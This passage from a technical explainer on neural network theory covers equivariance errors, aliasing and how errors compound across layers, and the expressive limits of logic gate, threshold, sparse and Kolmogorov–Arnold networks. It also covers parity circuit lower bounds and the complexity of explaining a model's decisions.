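which shortens $(3,4)$ from length 5 to length 4 and so gives $(2.4,3.2)$. Turning the input by 90 degrees gives $(-4,3)$, and the output turns with it to $(-3.2,2.4)$. *Gated nonlinearities* multiply a vector by an invariant number that the network computes separately. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* also describes nonlinearities that mix several vectors, with coefficients that depend on the inner products between them. For values that only change sign, it recommends odd functions such as tanh. Biases need the same care, because a rotation changes any nonzero constant vector.

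If the network only has to handle finitely many rotations, it can keep ReLU. For quarter turns, a layer applies each filter in four orientations and stores all four results. Turning the image then permutes these results and moves them to new positions, and ReLU commutes with permutations.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Convolutional networks for images are only approximately shift-equivariant, even though their convolutions are exactly equivariant away from the borders. One reason is that most of these networks reduce the resolution between layers. Keeping every second value of $(1,0,1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, but after a shift by one position it gives $(0,0)$.

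The general cause is *aliasing*. A grid of samples can represent waves only up to a certain frequency, and a wave above that limit has the same samples as a lower-frequency one. For example, four evenly spaced samples of a wave with three cycles around a ring can be $(1,0,-1,0)$, the same as for a wave with one cycle. Moving the three-cycle wave forward by a twelfth of the ring changes the samples to $(0,-1,0,1)$, which match the one-cycle wave moved *backward* by a quarter of the ring.

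A remedy is to remove the high frequencies before downsampling. Averaging each value of $(1,0,1,0)$ with its neighbour on the ring gives $\tfrac12$ everywhere, so shifting the input no longer changes the downsampled output. Richard Zhang's 2019 BlurPool layer blurs images this way.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) stress in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that activations cause aliasing too. ReLU commutes with shifts by whole pixels, but images can also move by fractions of a pixel. When ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, it creates sharp corners, which contain frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. Some designs therefore increase the resolution before applying an activation, or use a smoother activation.

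### Normalisation

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and usually applies learned weights and biases. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2025) proves exactly when such layers are equivariant. For shifts by whole pixels, the learned weights and biases must be the same at every position. For shifts by fractions of a pixel, the layer must also calculate the standard deviation over all positions. Otherwise it divides the image by a number that varies from pixel to pixel, which creates new high frequencies.

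Five layers were tested on hidden values from a ResNet-18 image classifier. The error is one minus the cosine similarity between the results of shifting before the layer and shifting after it.

| Layer | Standard deviation over | Error, whole pixels | Error, fractions of a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | images and positions | $9\times10^{-9}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| InstanceNorm | positions | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $7\times10^{-6}$ |
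| Alias-free LayerNorm | channels and positions | $9\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| LayerNorm, per position | channels | $5\times10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ |
| LayerNorm, whole image | channels and positions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last layer fails because it has separate learned weights for each position. Scanvic and colleagues simulated these weights partly with random numbers, so the value of 0.50 doesn't show how large the error would be in a trained network. Their shifts also wrap around the image, which leaves out errors at the borders.

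### Borders

Near the border of an image, a convolution lacks some of the neighbouring pixels it needs. Networks usually fill the gap with zeros, which gives them information about absolute position.

*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* shows how the resulting errors spread, with an example on five positions in a row, numbered 0 to 4. Each layer replaces every value with the sum of its neighbours' values. The symmetry moves positions 0 to 3 one step to the right, onto positions 1 to 4, and the test compares outputs only on these two sets of positions. A single layer passes it, but two layers do not:

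| | Input | After two layers | Compared part, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 at position 0 | $(1,0,1,0,0)$ | $1,0,1,0$ |
| Shifted | 1 at position 1 | $(0,2,0,1,0)$ | $2,0,1,0$ |

The shifted 1 can return to its starting position through either neighbour, but the original 1 has only one neighbour because there is no position $-1$. If the test covers only positions 1 and 2 and their images, 2 and 3, the results agree.

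The paper calculates how wide a strip to remove for any depth. If each of $n$ linear layers uses values up to $r$ pixels away, a strip of $\lfloor n/2\rfloor r$ pixels is enough, where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is $n/2$ rounded down. This is because the output is a sum over paths from input pixels to output pixels, and every point on a path is at most $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ steps from one end of the path. With nonlinear activations, the output is no longer such a sum, and the strip grows to $(n-1)r$.

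A trained network with four layers and $r=2$ confirmed the difference. For a quarter turn about a corner of a 16 by 12 pixel grid, its relative error was 0.11 with a strip of 4 pixels, 0.096 with 5, and about $10^{-15}$ with 6. A linear network already reached $10^{-15}$ with a strip of 4. For a shift by 3 pixels in one direction and 2 in the other, a strip of 4 leaves no part of this grid, so adding layers can leave no pixels where equivariance is guaranteed.

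Symmetries of the entire domain, such as reflections of the rectangle, need no strip at any depth. The equivariant networks preserved them up to rounding error. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task had relative errors of 1.3 to 1.4 for these symmetries, although the target function has them exactly.

### How errors add up

Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the equivariance error of layer $k$ on its own, meaning the largest possible distance between $f_k(Ty)$ and $T'f_k(y)$. Let $E_k$ be the error of the first $k$ layers together, and $L_k$ the Lipschitz constant of layer $k$. Write $F$ for the first $k-1$ layers, $T_0$ for the transformation of the network's input, and $T_k$ for the transformation after layer $k$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between $f_k(F(T_0x))$ and $T_kf_k(F(x))$ is at most

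$$\|f_k(F(T_0x))-f_k(T_{k-1}F(x))\|+\|f_k(T_{k-1}F(x))-T_kf_k(F(x))\| .$$

In the first term, layer $k$ receives two inputs that are at most $E_{k-1}$ apart. The second term is the layer's own error. Therefore

$$E_k\le L_kE_{k-1}+\varepsilon_k .$$

Each layer can multiply the error so far by its Lipschitz constant, and then adds its own. If every layer has an error of 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

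| Lipschitz constant of each layer | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.13 | about $8\times10^{15}$ |

If each layer has Lipschitz constant 1, all ten layers contribute equally to the total error. If the constant is 1.5, the first layer's error grows by a factor of $1.5^9\approx38$ and makes up about a third of the total, so the early layers contribute most.

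*VN-Transformer* (2022) uses this recursion for a network that processes points in three-dimensional space. Exact rotation equivariance rules out biases on its vector features, but without them training was numerically unstable for points close to the origin. The network therefore adds a bias vector of length $\varepsilon$ to each of a layer's $C$ output vectors. A rotation can change each bias vector by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the layer's error is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and 64 vectors, that is 0.000016. With these biases, accuracy at recognising 3D shapes rose from 88.5% to 90.8%. The paper gives no bound for the whole network, because the Lipschitz constants of its attention and activation layers were unknown.

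In a linear layer that is not exactly equivariant, the error grows with the size of the input, so the Lipschitz constants of earlier layers also matter. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) bounds a network's average error by a sum over layers of each layer's error multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the other layers.

Their training method penalises the part of each weight matrix that breaks the symmetry. To find this part, they average the matrix over all transformations and subtract the result. For the swap of two coordinates, for example,

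$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

where the first matrix on the right is equivariant and the second is the part to penalise. A designer can choose the strength of the penalty, which is useful when the data are only roughly symmetric. Berndt and Stühmer also point out that some recent models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, have given up built-in equivariance, partly because unrestricted networks can be faster and easier to train.

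Small errors matter more when a program applies the same network many times, as in simulations of moving molecules. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that an error of $\varepsilon$ per step can grow to order 1 after about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, or after only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps if the system is unstable. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the error can reach that size after a million steps if the Lipschitz constant is 1, but after only 33 if it is 1.5. These are worst cases. Independent errors in different layers partly cancel, and with constant 1 their sum typically grows only like the square root of the number of layers.

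### Measured errors

Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance errors of trained image classifiers. They shifted an image by a tiny amount, undid the shift at the output if the output was an image, and recorded how fast the result changed. The chain rule splits this rate into one contribution per layer, equal to the layer's own error multiplied by the derivative of all later layers. This method uses the network's actual derivatives instead of the worst-case constants in the recursion.

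In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and activations. In vision transformers, the initial step of cutting the image into patches contributed most. The breakdown was almost the same for rotated or stretched images, which supports aliasing as the common cause. However, contributions from different layers can cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the total error.

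They also compared 410 classifiers. More accurate models were more equivariant, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over the others. BlurPool reduced the equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training reduced it further. So a network can learn approximate equivariance that its layers do not guarantee. This learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as medical scans.

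*Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) removed the sources of error one after another in a network that represents 3D objects as functions on a sphere. The table shows the average relative error after a random rotation.

| Network | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
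| Downsampling that removes high frequencies | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Input without high frequencies | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Both changes and no activations | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The equivariance error is close to zero only when the activations are too. It does not always grow with depth, because later layers can reduce it. Downsampling that removes high frequencies slightly reduced the network's accuracy on rotated objects, from 86.9% to 85.8%.

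Rahman and Yeh (2025), in *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-Aliasing*, study networks that store each feature in 24 orientations. To save parameters, they keep only some of these orientations in later layers. Dropping orientations causes aliasing in the same way as dropping pixels, so they first apply a filter that removes features that vary too quickly from one orientation to the next. These are the results for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with accuracy averaged over rotations of the test images in steps of 10 degrees:

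| Downsampling factor | Error without filter | Error with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.322 | – | 37.1% | – |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.336 | 41.0% | 42.8% |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.379 | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.439 | 28.7% | 30.9% |

The filter lowered the error in all twelve comparisons on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with and without reflections. In a separate test on larger photographs, the error worsened with depth in a three-layer network. This network downsamples between layers, so the test cannot separate the effect of depth from that of repeated downsampling. Even with the filter, the error never reached zero, because rotating a square image moves its corners out of view.

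### What equivariant networks cannot compute

Equivariance rules out some functions. If a transformation $T$ leaves the input $x$ unchanged, the corresponding output transformation $T'$ must leave the output unchanged, because $f(x)=f(Tx)=T'f(x)$. A network that is equivariant under swapping two inputs therefore cannot turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$, so it cannot pick one of two identical candidates.

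Building a network from equivariant layers can also exclude some equivariant functions. The best-known case is networks for graphs. In a *message-passing* network, every node has a vector, and each layer updates it from the node's own vector and the collection of its neighbours' vectors, using the same rule for all nodes. Renumbering the nodes only reorders the vectors, so the network is permutation-equivariant.

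If all nodes start with the same vector, such a network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each, so all nodes receive the same information in every layer and their vectors stay equal. No choice of weights or depth changes this, so the network cannot check whether a graph is connected, even though that function is invariant.

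The *Weisfeiler-Leman test* describes this limit in general. It starts by giving all nodes the same colour. In each round, it recolours the nodes so that two nodes still share a colour only if they shared one before and their neighbours had the same number of nodes of each colour. By induction, nodes with the same colour after $k$ rounds have the same vector after $k$ message-passing layers. The network therefore cannot distinguish two graphs that the test cannot distinguish. In 2018, Xu et al. and Morris et al. independently showed that suitable message-passing networks are as powerful as the test.

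*Higher-order* networks store a value for every pair or larger group of nodes. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and 0 otherwise. Multiplying such matrices commutes with renumbering the nodes, so a network can use it as a layer. The diagonal of $A^3$ counts the three-step walks from each node back to itself. Each node has none in the ring and two in the triangles, one in each direction, so this network tells the graphs apart. But Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that for every group size, there are different graphs that the corresponding version of the test cannot separate.

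If the features can be as large as necessary, equivariant networks can approximate every continuous equivariant function on a closed, bounded region, for any finite collection $G$ of transformations that forms a group. Start with an unrestricted network $N$ that approximates such a function $f$ to within $\varepsilon$, and average it over the transformations:

$$\bar N(x)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{T\in G}T'^{-1}N(Tx).$$

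Transforming $x$ only reorders the terms of the average and transforms the result, so $\bar N$ is exactly equivariant. If the transformations map the region to itself and preserve distances between outputs, every term is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, and so is the average. The layers of $\bar N$ are also equivariant, because they contain one copy of $N$ for each transformation, transforming the input permutes these copies, and ReLU commutes with permutations.

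This takes four copies for quarter turns, but 3,628,800 for a graph with ten nodes, one for each way to number the nodes. Some symmetries allow constructions that need much less computation. For a set of $n$ numbers, the sum of the numbers, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their $n$th powers determine the set. An unrestricted network that takes these $n$ sums as input can therefore approximate every continuous function of the numbers that does not depend on their order.

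## Which constraints on single units disappear in the whole network?

Few units are easier to understand than a NAND gate, the negation of AND, yet four of them compute XOR:

$$m=\mathrm{NAND}(x,y),\quad p=\mathrm{NAND}(x,m),\quad q=\mathrm{NAND}(m,y),\quad \mathrm{XOR}(x,y)=\mathrm{NAND}(p,q).$$

| $x,\ y$ | $m$ | $p$ | $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
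| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By Post's theorem, networks of NAND gates can compute every Boolean function, so requiring every unit to be a NAND gate does not limit which Boolean functions the network can compute. Several other restrictions on units also disappear in the whole network, some after one layer and others gradually.

### Networks made of logic gates

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues trained networks in which every unit is a two-input logic gate. There are 16 such gates, including AND, XOR and the two constants. The wiring is random and fixed, so training only determines which gate each unit uses.

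Gradient descent cannot choose between gates directly, because their outputs jump between 0 and 1. During training, the network therefore replaces bits with probabilities. If two independent bits are 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, their AND is 1 with probability $ab$, and their XOR with probability $a+b-2ab$. Each unit computes a weighted average of the results of all 16 gates, and training adjusts the weights. Afterwards, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which changed the accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1%. To classify a digit, the network counts the 1s in a separate group of output gates for each class. It processed over a million images per second on one processor core, with an accuracy above 97.5%.

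*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reports 99.35% accuracy on MNIST and, with 61 million gates, 86.29% on CIFAR-10. Later versions of these networks handle sequences and regression, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

These networks can represent every Boolean function, but training does not always make good use of additional gates. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that accuracy levelled off as they widened the layers, because the learned groups of gates became more alike. They acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate than convolutional networks and transformers.

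*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that randomly wired networks also gain little from additional layers. An early gate in such a network affects almost all outputs, and the training signals from different outputs can cancel. In the paper's alternative, each gate takes one input from a gate in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. With this wiring, accuracy kept improving up to 150 layers.

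### Threshold units

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. If it has weights $w_1,w_2$ and is on when the weighted sum reaches $t$, it would need

$$0<t,\qquad w_1\ge t,\qquad w_2\ge t,\qquad w_1+w_2<t .$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2\ge2t>t$, which contradicts the last one. Two units are enough if the output unit also receives the inputs. Let $h$ be 1 when $x_1+x_2\ge2$, and let the output be 1 when $x_1+x_2-2h\ge1$. For the input $(1,1)$, $h$ lowers the sum from 2 to 0, so the output is 0.

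As the number of inputs grows, a single threshold unit can compute a smaller share of the possible Boolean functions. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. A network with one hidden layer can compute every Boolean function, because each can be written as an OR of ANDs, as shown earlier, and threshold units can act as both kinds of gate.

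### Few inputs per unit

If every unit reads at most $k$ values, a unit in layer $L$ can depend on up to $k^L$ network inputs. With $k = 2$, that is 1,024 inputs after ten layers. A tree of XOR gates reaches this limit by computing the *parity* of 1,024 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so changing any bit changes the output.

This restriction still matters in shallow networks. Petersen and colleagues' networks have between four and eight layers, so each output gate depends on at most 256 input bits, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Only the final count combines information from more of the image.

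The wiring can also slow the growth. In the design of An and colleagues, each layer adds at most one new input bit to a chain of gates, so after 150 layers an output gate depends on at most 151 bits. At any depth, there are even functions of four bits that no such chain can compute, such as

$$(x_1\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_2)\ \mathrm{OR}\ (x_3\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_4).$$

Every two-input gate is either affine modulo 2 or an AND gate, possibly with its inputs or output negated. If all gates in the chain are affine, so is the function. Otherwise, the last non-affine gate's output becomes constant when the image bit it reads is set to a suitable value. All later gates are affine, so the whole function then becomes affine. But fixing any one bit of the function above leaves either an AND of two bits or an expression like $x_2\ \mathrm{OR}\ (x_3\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_4)$, neither of which is affine. This limit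 applies to single output gates, not to the class scores, which count the 1s from many chains.

### Sparse weights

A product of sparse matrices can be dense. The following matrix, an example of a *Hadamard matrix*, has no zeros:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}
1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\
1&-1&1&-1&1&-1&1&-1\\
1&1&-1&-1&1&1&-1&-1\\
1&-1&-1&1&1&-1&-1&1\\
1&1&1&1&-1&-1&-1&-1\\
1&-1&1&-1&-1&1&-1&1\\
1&1&-1&-1&-1&-1&1&1\\
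1&-1&-1&1&-1&1&1&-1
\end{pmatrix}=B_3B_2B_1 .$$

Each of its three factors has only two nonzero entries per row, with dots here for zeros:

$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}
1&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
1&-1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&1&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&1&-1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&1&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&-1&\cdot&\cdot\\
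\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&1\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&-1
\end{pmatrix}$$

$$B_2=\begin{pmatrix}
1&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&1&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
1&\cdot&-1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&1&\cdot&-1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&1&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&1\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&-1&\cdot\\
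\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&-1
\end{pmatrix}$$

$$B_3=\begin{pmatrix}
1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1\\
1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&-1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&-1&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&-1&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&-1
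\end{pmatrix}$$

Each factor replaces pairs of values with their sums and differences. $B_1$ pairs neighbours, $B_2$ pairs values two places apart, and $B_3$ pairs values four places apart. If the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, two values are nonzero after $B_1$, four after $B_2$ and all eight after $B_3$. In the same way, ten sparse layers with 20,480 nonzero weights in total produce a dense matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, which has over a million entries.

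Most $8\times8$ matrices are not products of three such factors, because the factors have only 48 nonzero entries in total, while the matrix has 64 independent entries. With enough layers, however, every matrix is a product of sparse matrices. Gaussian elimination turns any square matrix into a diagonal one by swapping rows or columns and adding multiples of one to another. Each step, and its inverse, is multiplication by a matrix with at most two nonzero entries per row, so undoing the steps writes the original matrix as a product of sparse matrices.

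### Low degree

Composing $L$ quadratic functions can give a polynomial of degree $2^L$. For example, squaring $x$ ten times gives $x^{1024}$. A quadratic unit can also multiply two values, so networks of such units can compute any polynomial if they are deep enough.

At a fixed depth, widening the network does not remove the limit on the degree. The best quadratic approximation of $|x|$ between $-1$ and $1$ is $x^2+\tfrac18$, which has a maximum error of $\tfrac18$. For large degrees $d$, the smallest possible error is about $0.28/d$, a result that goes back to Sergei Bernstein. Ten layers of quadratic units produce a polynomial of degree at most 1024, so they cannot reduce the error below about 0.0003, while two ReLU units compute $|x|$ exactly.

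### Functions of one variable

A sum of one-variable functions, $f(x)+g(y)$, cannot equal $xy$. For any such sum, the values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same total as the values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. For $xy$, these totals are 1 and 0. But one hidden layer is enough to compute products, using an identity that appears in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2 .$$

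The hidden layer computes $x+y$ and $x-y$, and the output layer applies a one-variable function to each and adds the results. For $x=3$ and $y=5$, the network computes $16-1=15$.

The *Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem* extends this from products to all continuous functions. If $f$ is continuous for inputs between 0 and 1, then there are continuous one-variable functions $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$ such that

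$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^n\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big).$$

For two inputs, that makes ten inner functions and five outer ones. The inner functions can be the same for every $f$.

The theorem inspired *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs), which learn a one-variable function for each connection and whose units only add the results. A designer can plot every learned function, but the theorem implies that this structure alone does not exclude any continuous function, even with one hidden layer.

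The functions in the theorem can be too irregular to learn in practice. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains that inner functions with continuous slopes cannot work for every $f$. *Singularity Formation* (2026) notes that the functions can even be fractal, but predicts that smooth functions will be enough for deeper KANs, because many functions in science are smooth and combine simple parts.

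Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, studies KANs in which every connection applies either an affine function or one fixed continuous function $\sigma$. With unlimited depth, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region if $\sigma$ is not affine. With exactly two hidden layers, they can do so only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, because a polynomial $\sigma$ would make the network's output a polynomial of bounded degree.

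In deep networks, a polynomial $\sigma$ is enough because it can produce squares. For $\sigma(t)=t^3$, for example,

$$t^2=\tfrac13\big((t+1)^3-t^3-3t-1\big).$$

Squares give products by the identity above, and repeated products and sums give every polynomial. Polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region.

### Parity with few layers

Some Boolean functions need very many AND, OR and NOT gates if the circuit's depth is fixed. Parity is the standard example. NOT gates do not count towards size or depth, and AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. Håstad explains in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* that if the number of inputs per gate were limited, a circuit of fixed depth could not depend on all its inputs.

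With two layers, parity of $n$ bits takes exactly $2^{n-1}+1$ gates. Shafer (2018) gives a short proof in *PARITY ∉ AC0*. Suppose the output gate is an OR of AND gates. If an AND gate outputs 1 without reading some input, flipping that input changes the parity, but the gate and the circuit still output 1. Each AND gate that can output 1 must therefore read every input, so it detects only one combination of values. Half of all combinations have odd parity, so the circuit needs $2^{n-1}$ AND gates and the OR gate. The same argument works with AND and OR exchanged.

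Additional layers reduce the size dramatically. For 100 inputs, one can compute the parity of ten groups of ten, and then the parity of the ten results. Writing the groups' parities as ANDs of ORs, and the final one as an OR of ANDs, puts two layers of AND gates next to each other. These merge into one, which leaves three layers in total. The table gives the size of this circuit and some others:

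| Layers | Gates for the parity of 100 inputs | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $6\times10^{29}$ | an OR of ANDs |
| 3 | 10,753 | ten groups of ten |
| 4 | 577 | groups of four, combined in fives and again in fives |
| 21 | 396 | a tree of 99 XORs, each made of four NAND gates |

But no fixed depth is enough to keep the size polynomial in $n$, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, proved. Håstad later showed that for depth $k$ and sufficiently large $n$, parity needs more than

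$$2^{\,c\,n^{1/(k-1)}}\quad\text{gates, where } c=10^{-k/(k-1)} .$$

Apart from the constant $c$, this matches the construction with groups. For polynomial size, the depth must grow at least about as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$.

Both proofs fix most of the inputs at random. Parity then becomes the parity of the remaining inputs, or its negation, so it is still hard to compute. But the circuit becomes much simpler, because a single 1 determines the output of an OR gate and a single 0 determines that of an AND gate. Håstad's *switching lemma* shows that, after this step, an AND of small ORs can very probably be rewritten as an OR of small ANDs. In Shafer's version, if each OR has at most $k$ inputs and a share $p<\tfrac15$ of the variables stays free, the probability that the rewritten form needs an AND of more than $t$ inputs is below $(10pk)^t$. With $k=5$, $p=0.01$ and $t=10$, that probability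 is less than one in a thousand.

After this switch, the new OR gates merge with the OR gates in the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. Repeating the process leaves two layers whose bottom gates have few inputs. But in a two-layer parity circuit, each bottom gate must read every remaining input. If the original circuit was too small, more inputs remain than a bottom gate can read, which is a contradiction.

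### Parity with other units

Threshold units avoid this lower bound. One hidden layer of $n$ threshold units can compute the parity of $n$ bits. Unit $i$ turns on when at least $i$ inputs are 1, and the output adds the units with alternating signs. If three inputs are 1, the output is $1-1+1=1$. Furst and colleagues use a similar construction to show that computing a majority vote with AND, OR and NOT gates also takes more than polynomial size at any fixed depth. If a polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth could compute majority, replacing each majority gate in the construction with that circuit would give a parity circuit within the same limits.

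ReLU networks need even fewer units. Composing ten copies of the tent map gives a function that equals 0 at even multiples of $1/1024$ and 1 at odd multiples. Applying this function to the sum of 1,024 bits divided by 1,024 gives the parity of the bits. This takes 20 ReLU units in ten hidden layers.

Comparable lower bounds for threshold networks require further restrictions. In *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Håstad and Goldmann prove that some functions need exponentially many units in a three-layer threshold network if all weights are equal and each first-layer unit receives few inputs. They also prove that, for every depth $k$, there is a monotone function that a linear-size network of AND and OR gates can compute in $k$ layers, but that a monotone threshold network with $k-1$ layers needs exponentially many units to compute.

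### Which combinations of limits restrict the function

Here $L$ is the number of all layers, including the output layer:

| Limit on each unit | Functions at unlimited depth | Functions with $L$ layers of any width |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR or NOT gate | all Boolean functions | all Boolean functions if $L\ge2$ |
| Threshold unit | all Boolean functions | all Boolean functions if $L\ge2$ |
| Two-input gate | all Boolean functions | only functions of at most $2^L$ inputs |
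| Linear, two nonzero weights | all linear maps | only matrices with at most $2^L$ nonzero entries per row |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | all polynomials | only polynomials of degree at most $2^L$ |
| Sum of one-variable functions | all continuous functions | all continuous functions if $L\ge2$ |

Limiting depth is therefore enough to restrict networks whose units have few inputs, few weights or a low degree. Restricting networks of AND and OR gates also requires a limit on size.

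Limiting only the number of gates also excludes most functions. Describing a circuit of 20,000 two-input gates with 20 inputs takes about 33 bits per gate, 4 for its type and 29 for the sources of its two inputs, or about 650,000 bits in total. A table of a Boolean function of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 bits, so most of these functions need more than 20,000 gates. However, this limit does not guarantee any of the properties that designers usually want. The parity of 20 bits needs only 76 NAND gates, but it is not monotone and changes whenever exactly one input changes.

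## Does a network built from readable parts stay readable?

A person can follow the four-gate XOR network from the previous section using a four-row table. The largest logic gate network in that section has 61 million gates, each just as simple, but too many for anyone to follow.

Whether readability survives composition depends on what "readable" means. A network is *traceable* if a person can follow its computation from input to output. It is *efficiently explainable* if an algorithm can quickly answer questions about its decisions, such as which inputs determined them. Its parts are *causally tested* if removing or changing them affects the output as their descriptions predict. A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an algorithm can quickly explain any decision made by a decision tree with a million branches, but no person can survey the whole tree.

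Monotonicity and convexity depend only on the function a network computes, but readability also depends on how the network computes it, so the preserved-relation test does not apply to readability.

### Explaining one decision

Suppose that a bank approves a loan if

$$4x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_4\ge5,$$

where the inputs are 1 or 0 depending on whether the applicant has a steady income, savings, a guarantor and an earlier loan that they repaid. An applicant with the values $(1,1,1,0)$ scores 7 and gets the loan.

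A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Income and savings are a sufficient reason here because together they give 6 points, but income alone is not, because it gives only 4. The earlier method based on convex and monotone parts does not guarantee that the pixels it highlights are a sufficient reason.

One can also find the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, the income. Another option is to fix some inputs and count how many combinations of the others keep the decision. With only the income fixed, seven of the eight combinations lead to approval. *Shapley values* divide the responsibility among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected output from learning that input, averaged over all orders of learning the inputs.

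Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used the difficulty of such questions to compare kinds of models. They call one kind more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier complexity class:

- *Polynomial*: the running time of some algorithm grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size.
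- *NP-complete* and *coNP-complete*: no polynomial algorithm exists unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
- *$\Sigma_2^p$-complete*: probably still hard for a program that could solve NP problems instantly.
- *#P-complete*: as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem.

For a linear model like the bank's, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. An algorithm ranks the inputs by how much changing each would lower the score, then fixes them in that order until changing the rest can no longer reverse the decision. A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. To check a sufficient reason, an algorithm only has to confirm that the fixed values rule out every leaf with the opposite decision.

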